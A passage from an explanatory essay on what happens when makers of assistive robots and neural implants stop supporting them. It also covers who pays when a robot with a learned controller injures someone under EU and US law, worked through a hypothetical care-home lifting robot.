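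Doerr received his implant in 2019 and lost support within about a year, which looks like abandonment on any reading. Straight's machine was more than eight years old, so Lifeward's five years had ended. Straight would still have a complaint under the third part of the definition, because the watch's failure made the whole device ineffective. The two parts can conflict, and a maker could set a short support period and use it to refuse even a trivial repair. A better rule would let full support end on the stated date but keep parts and instructions available for longer.

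A company with no money is also unlikely to keep its promises, as Embodied's customers learned. Akodad and colleagues found that European rules require makers to give six months' notice before withdrawing a device but do not guarantee a replacement. US law does not oblige makers of devices under the rare-condition exemption to keep supplying them. Akodad and colleagues propose compulsory "exit insurance" for devices of this kind, and Yang and colleagues suggest insurance or money held in escrow for companion robots. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* describes a partial precedent in Dutch trials of spinal cord stimulators, where the sponsor paid for support and removal for a set time before the patient's insurer took over.

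The main objection is that the cost falls hardest on small makers with few customers. Suppose a team to repair and advise on the Argus II cost $1 million a year. Over ten years, that would be about $28,600 for each of 350 users, nearly a fifth of the roughly $150,000 Medicare paid for the device. The same $10 million spread over 50,000 wheelchairs would be $200 each. An insurer would also charge young companies the most, because they are the most likely to fail, and some useful devices might never reach the market. Pooling the risk across all makers would lower the price for new companies but make established ones pay for their competitors' failures. For a device that a person cannot safely do without, that seems a fair price for selling in the market. The case is weaker for a $799 toy, where a refund or a working offline mode may be enough.

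### The user's right to accept risk

Lifeward's five-year limit also raises the question of who should decide that an old device is too dangerous. Disability-rights advocates defend what Robert Perske, writing in 1972 about people with intellectual disabilities, called the dignity of risk. He argued that overprotection takes away the ordinary risks through which people live and learn. An adult who may ride horses or climb mountains should be able to walk in an eight-year-old exoskeleton. Straight knew what a fall could do to him and how not walking affected his body, but Lifeward's rule did not account for the effects of not walking.

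The argument has limits. A heavy wheelchair that brakes late can injure a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. A child cannot agree in advance to losing a companion robot, so parents have to judge that risk for them. Owners who must choose between an unsupported device and no device have little freedom, and a maker can cite their choice to escape its duties. Embodied's release made owners responsible for every risk of OpenMoxie but did not describe those risks. Whether such a disclaimer protects a company from liability is a separate legal question.

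Implant developers sometimes appeal to consent when discussing the end of support. One developer in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* argued that ending support after an early trial is a grey area, because participants hear many times that they may not benefit and still agree to take part. But a person who accepts that an implant may not work has not agreed to lose one that does, so the consent discussion has to cover that outcome separately. *Consent in flux* cites interviews with 44 researchers and trial participants, which found no clear standard even on whether patients should keep an implant or have it removed after a trial.

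*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* supports talking through technical support, fallback options, removal and the cost of changing devices in advance, though the law does not require this everywhere. For an assistive robot, a buyer would need to know:

- how long the maker has tested the device for, and which parts are likely to wear out first;
- what still works without the server, the account or the app;
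- when support ends, and whether any money or outside body stands behind the promise;
- what a doctor, dentist or paramedic has to know, in a document that the user keeps;
- how the learned controller will behave once nobody retrains it.

The end of retraining matters most to people whose condition changes, because they then have to notice for themselves when the robot's predictions no longer fit them.

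The maker also has to tell users bad news promptly. In March 2020, Second Sight's users could not weigh any risk because they did not know the company had laid off the people they relied on. With a few months' warning, Perk could have asked for a spare processor while his own still worked, and Doerr could have asked the engineers about MRI scans before they left.

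## Who pays for harm under European and US law

Users bore most of the loss when support for the Argus II and Moxie ended, but when a robot injures someone, the law may make somebody else pay. Who pays depends on the country, the date the robot went on sale and, in the United States, the route by which it reached the market.

A hypothetical accident makes the differences easier to compare. A care home buys a robot that helps residents out of bed. The maker built the robot's controller on another company's model. A therapist recommended the robot for one resident and set its lifting limits. The maker installs a retrained model overnight, and the next morning the robot misjudges where the resident's weight is, relaxes its arms too early and drops her. She breaks a hip, and her health insurer pays for the operation. Courts have decided few cases about learned controllers, so predicting the outcome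 of her case is partly guesswork.

### Europe's new product liability law

Since 1985, EU law has let people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, a rule called strict liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date from 9 December.

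A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it drops someone in 2030. A large enough update might bring it under the new ones, because under the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) a substantially modified product counts as a new one.

The new directive counts software as a product, whether stored in the robot or run on a server, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. The resident can therefore claim against the robot's maker, and also against the model's supplier if a defect in the model made the robot defective. Each is liable to her for the whole sum, and whichever pays can seek to recover money from the other. The robot's maker may agree not to do this to a small software company, but that does not affect the resident's claim. If the maker is based outside the EU, as WHILL is, she can also claim against the importer.

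She has to prove her injury, the defect, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Warnings alone cannot make a defective robot safe. Courts must consider the specific needs of the intended users, which helps her because people who need lifting usually cannot break their own fall.

If the retrained model drops half as many residents as the old one, the maker would argue that it cannot be defective because it is safer on average. A resident it dropped would reply that nobody expects a lifting robot to drop them, and that the old model had lifted her safely every day. The directive does not settle the point, though a court would probably side with her after a plain fall. The outcome would be less certain for a wheelchair that brakes slightly late at one kerb in 10,000.

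### Harmful updates and missing ones

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates counts as having control, so the care robot's maker cannot avoid liability for such a defect by showing that the robot was sound on delivery. The recitals apply the same reasoning to products that learn in use, so the maker remains liable if the robot develops harmful behaviour by itself.

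If the old model had dropped her and the maker had known about the fault for months, the maker could be liable for failing to send a fix, although the directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates. If the maker had sent a fix and the care home had not installed it, the recitals suggest that the maker would not be liable for the missing update. The resident would then have to claim against the home, even though she had no say in when it installed updates.

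A court may also reduce compensation for people who negligently failed to install their own updates. Someone who missed an update because they could not hold down two buttons on a WHILL controller while pressing a third was arguably not negligent, and a manufacturer that had made updating difficult would have a weak case for arguing otherwise.

The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A maker that planned for monthly retraining in its first risk assessment could therefore argue that the retrained models do not restart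 the period.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to data and other property. It does not cover the defective product itself or the loss of its use. If the update had only stopped the robot and left the resident in bed for a week, she would have no claim under the directive unless she had become ill, for example with a pressure sore. The directive therefore does not compensate users for most of the harm that comes from depending on a robot.

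Makers cannot exclude this liability by contract, so Embodied's disclaimer for OpenMoxie would not have blocked a claim under the new rules. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and lawyers could argue over whether the last release from a company that is closing qualifies.

### Getting the evidence

The resident does not have the robot's records, but once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. This could include the model's version history, its test results and any log of moments when the new model would have acted differently from the old one. The court can limit disclosure to what is proportionate, protect trade secrets, and require the maker to present the material in a form she can understand. The maker can also ask her for evidence, such as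 care records.

The court must presume that the robot was defective if any of the following applies:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the resident shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in foreseeable use;
- despite the disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect is likely.

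The fourth rule can also apply to the link between the defect and the injury. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council name machine learning as one source of this difficulty of proof, and say that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Dropping a person during an ordinary lift probably counts as an obvious malfunction, so the fourth rule matters more for subtle errors such as late braking.

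The maker might still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with existing scientific knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the maker itself knew. If the model fails once in a million lifts, the maker could argue that no feasible trial would have found the error. The resident could reply that engineers know trained models make rare errors, and that the maker chose to rely on such a model to hold her weight.

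Whether this defence is available depends on the country. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland excludes it, while Germany keeps it for most products. A patient injured in the same kind of fall could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Reed Smith found no public progress in five countries. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that Austria still had no government bill five days before the deadline. A directive binds governments, not companies, so a resident in a late country generally cannot use it against the maker until the national law is in force.

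### The care home, the therapist and the insurer

The directive leaves claims against the home and the therapist to national law, under which the resident usually has to prove fault or a breach of contract. The home might be at fault if it ignored a notice about the new model or left nobody nearby to help. The therapist might be at fault for setting careless limits, but probably not for a model introduced after the assessment. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

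The home's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the resident. The home could also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot and put it back into service, for instance by retraining the model on its residents' data without the maker's consent.

The health insurer can take over the resident's claim for the costs it has paid. Insurers could also help to detect faults. An insurer that pays for hip operations for residents of hundreds of homes might notice that they became more common after an update, which a single resident could not see.

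### European safety rules before sale

Liability also depends on safety law, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that the product is defective. The rules for a lifting robot depend on the purpose its maker gives it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a medical purpose includes compensating for an injury or disability. A maker could sell the same robot as an aid for anyone getting out of a chair and argue that it has no medical purpose.

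| | Robot sold as a medical device | Robot without a medical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | MDR, in force | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 |
| Outside assessment before sale | Needed for most devices, but not for most in Class I | Needed if a self-evolving learned system performs a safety function |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | From 2 August 2028, if the device needs outside assessment | Do not apply directly |

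The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for high-risk systems on data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

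The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the high-risk duties, as the French occupational safety body EUROGIP explains. The Commission can instead add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to limit their liability by basing their risk assessments on the current state of science and technology until harmonised standards appear.

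Two gaps could affect the care robot. The Machinery Regulation's rule on outside assessment covers "self-evolving" systems, but it is unclear whether this includes a model that stops learning before release. For medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only if the MDR requires an outside assessment. Taylor Wessing calls this exception narrow because most AI devices need such an assessment. But EU guidance treats ordinary wheelchairs and patient hoists as Class I devices, which their makers usually certify themselves. If a lifting robot or a wheelchair with a learned controller stayed in that class, it could fall outside the high-risk duties even though its errors could break bones.

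In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission could add specific requirements later, according to *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. Parliament's health committee largely kept the overall revision, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported, and the full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026.

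The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its own position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that this position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members earn money from such checks, but patient advocates share part of the concern. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued against a similar change during the Omnibus negotiations, because devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful duties attached.

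The change would also affect the resident's claim. If the AI Act's rules on data and logging applied to the robot, a breach of any rule meant to prevent her kind of injury would trigger the presumption of defect. Without those rules, she would need to find a breach of the MDR or rely on another presumption. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

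In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Federal law bars states from setting safety requirements for a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court treats the duties that juries enforce in injury cases as state requirements, so a person's right to sue depends on how much the FDA has required of that device.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through the 510(k) route. The Court let her claims proceed because FDA had compared the device with an earlier one and had not required any particular design. It noted that an average 510(k) review took 20 hours, while premarket approval took 1,200.

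*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the maker could not change the design without permission. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred the state-law claims against the maker. Justice Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device has harmed but not the patients it has helped. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress passed the device law to protect patients and did not mean to take away their right to compensation.

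Patients can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke an FDA requirement and state law independently makes that conduct wrongful. But the requirements are often in confidential files, and courts disagree about how much a patient must know before the maker has to disclose them. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of such suits over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads, which the company had withdrawn in 2007 because they could fracture.

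Most assistive robots reach the US market through the 510(k) route or without review, so the resident could probably sue. If FDA began to require premarket approval for lifting robots, future residents would have stronger evidence of safety before sale but would lose most of their right to sue. FDA's idea of allowing more uncertainty before sale would make this trade worse for users of approved devices, because they would bear the losses from a risk that FDA had knowingly accepted.

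The maker of an approved device might also claim protection from lawsuits over a model it retrained under an authorised PCCP. If the maker skipped one of the plan's tests, an injured person could argue that it violated a federal requirement.

### Proof, warnings and the therapist in the United States

State laws differ, but a claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The resident can point to the previous model, which lifted her without trouble until the night before. The maker would answer that the previous model dropped more people overall. Many courts also let a jury infer a defect when that kind of accident does not normally happen without one.

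She could not use the maker's later return to the old model to prove the defect, because federal evidence rules exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident for that purpose. Under EU law too, a better version does not by itself show that the earlier one was defective. Her claim over missing updates would be weaker under American law than under EU law. Many states require makers to warn of dangers they discover after sale, but makers seldom have to upgrade products already in use.

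Her claim against the model's supplier would be less certain in the US than in Europe. A component supplier is usually liable if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product. The supplier of a general language model could argue that the model worked as described and that the robot's maker used it badly. US courts have also disagreed about whether software sold on its own is a product.

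Warnings also matter more in the United States. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states follow, the maker of a prescription device can meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. If the care robot were a prescription device and the maker had told the therapist that the new model held light people less firmly, the resident might have no warning claim against the maker and would have to sue the therapist for not passing the warning on. The rule depends on a clinician weighing the risks for each patient, which is doubtful when the model changes every month after a single assessment.

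In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court ruled that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the clinician. By the same reasoning, a maker might have to warn a care home that buys its robot. For a wheelchair sold over the counter, such as a WHILL, the maker has to warn the user directly.

Claims against the home would usually allege negligence, and an arbitration clause in the admission contract may keep them out of court. Many US states also cap damages for pain and suffering in claims against health care providers. The new directive bars EU countries from capping a maker's liability.

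| Who | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Liable without fault, including for updates | Usually open to suit, but largely protected after premarket approval |
| Model supplier | Liable alongside the maker if the model was defective | Depends on its part in the design and on the state |
| Care home | Fault or contract, under national law | Negligence, sometimes in arbitration |
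| Therapist | Fault, under national law | Negligence, and sometimes the person the maker had to warn |
| Health insurer | Pays first and can recover from the maker | Pays first and can often recover from the resident's award |
| Resident | Bears losses outside the directive and any she cannot prove | Bears the same kinds of loss, plus her lawyer's share |

### Proposals on AI liability

Two bills from 2025 would move US law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let injured people sue under federal law and treat AI systems as products, which would settle whether the model in the care robot is a product. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from suits when professionals use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. If the act covered the therapist's use of the robot,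 the resident could lose the claim against the model's supplier while the therapist stayed liable.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over reviving the withdrawn directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. For the care robot, the new product liability directive already does much of what the Socialists and Greens want. Reviving the withdrawn directive would mainly help the resident bring a claim against the care home. The AI Act sets safety duties but does not provide compensation, so Kokalari's argument leaves open who pays the resident's hospital bill.

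### What makers object to

Makers argue that strict liability punishes them for errors no one can eliminate. A company that prevents ten falls for each one it causes would pay for that fall without being rewarded for the ten it prevented. High costs could keep useful robots off the market, which would most hurt the people who depend on them. But someone pays for the fall in any case, and the maker can spread the cost over every robot it sells, while an injured resident cannot.

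Companies may also fear that each update creates new liability. EU law partly addresses this by making the lack of a safety update a possible ground for liability too, so a maker cannot protect itself by withholding one. But a maker still has some reason to hold back an optional improvement, such as a model that would lift people more comfortably, because it would be responsible for a new error but not for the old model's discomfort.

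The industry's objection to overlapping rules is stronger. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* favours one set of AI requirements within the device rules instead of parallel duties under the MDR and the AI Act. Documenting the same test twice does not make anyone safer. A single set of requirements would serve users equally well if it kept the same duties on data, logging and monitoring.

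### What each system leaves with the user

The resident's position would differ under four ways of paying for harm, which countries usually combine.

| System | Who pays | What she has to show | What stays with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Whoever was careless | Carelessness and its link to the fall | The whole loss if everyone acted reasonably |
| Strict liability | Maker or supplier | A defect and its link to the fall | Losses that no defect caused, or that a bankrupt maker cannot pay |
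| No-fault compensation | A fund | That the robot injured her | Anything above the fund's limits |
| Insurance | An insurer | That the policy covers the loss | Premiums and exclusions |

Fault-based liability is the worst fit for learned controllers, because a model can make a harmful error even when its engineers, the care home and the therapist all took reasonable care. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but an injured resident still has to bring a claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of injured residents claim, 60% of those win, and each winner recovers two-thirds of her loss after legal costs. The average injured resident then recovers 20% of her loss. Legal presumptions that raised the success rate to 90% would increase this to 30%, while having every resident claim at the old success rate would increase it to 40%. Helping residents to claim could therefore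 matter as much as helping them to win, especially where many have dementia or no relative to act for them.

No-fault schemes are meant to compensate people who never sue. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries this way since 1974 and bars most lawsuits for compensation in return. In the US, a tax on each vaccine dose finances a fund for vaccine injuries. The EU directive lets member states set up schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot get compensation from anyone, including when the maker no longer exists.

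A compensation fund for robot injuries could be cheap. If 5,000 robots caused 3.65 injuries a year, and each injury cost $100,000, an annual levy of $73 per robot would cover them. But a flat levy charges careful and careless makers the same. Basing the levy on each maker's injury record would restore some pressure to improve, though a new company would have no record to judge.

Insurance determines whether the other systems can pay compensation. The MDR requires device makers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size, while US device law has no such general requirement. EU lawmakers were unsure about the availability of product liability insurance, so they required the Commission to report on it every few years. The resident's own health insurance would pay for her new hip, but often not for a carer if she could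 no longer get out of bed even with the robot's help.
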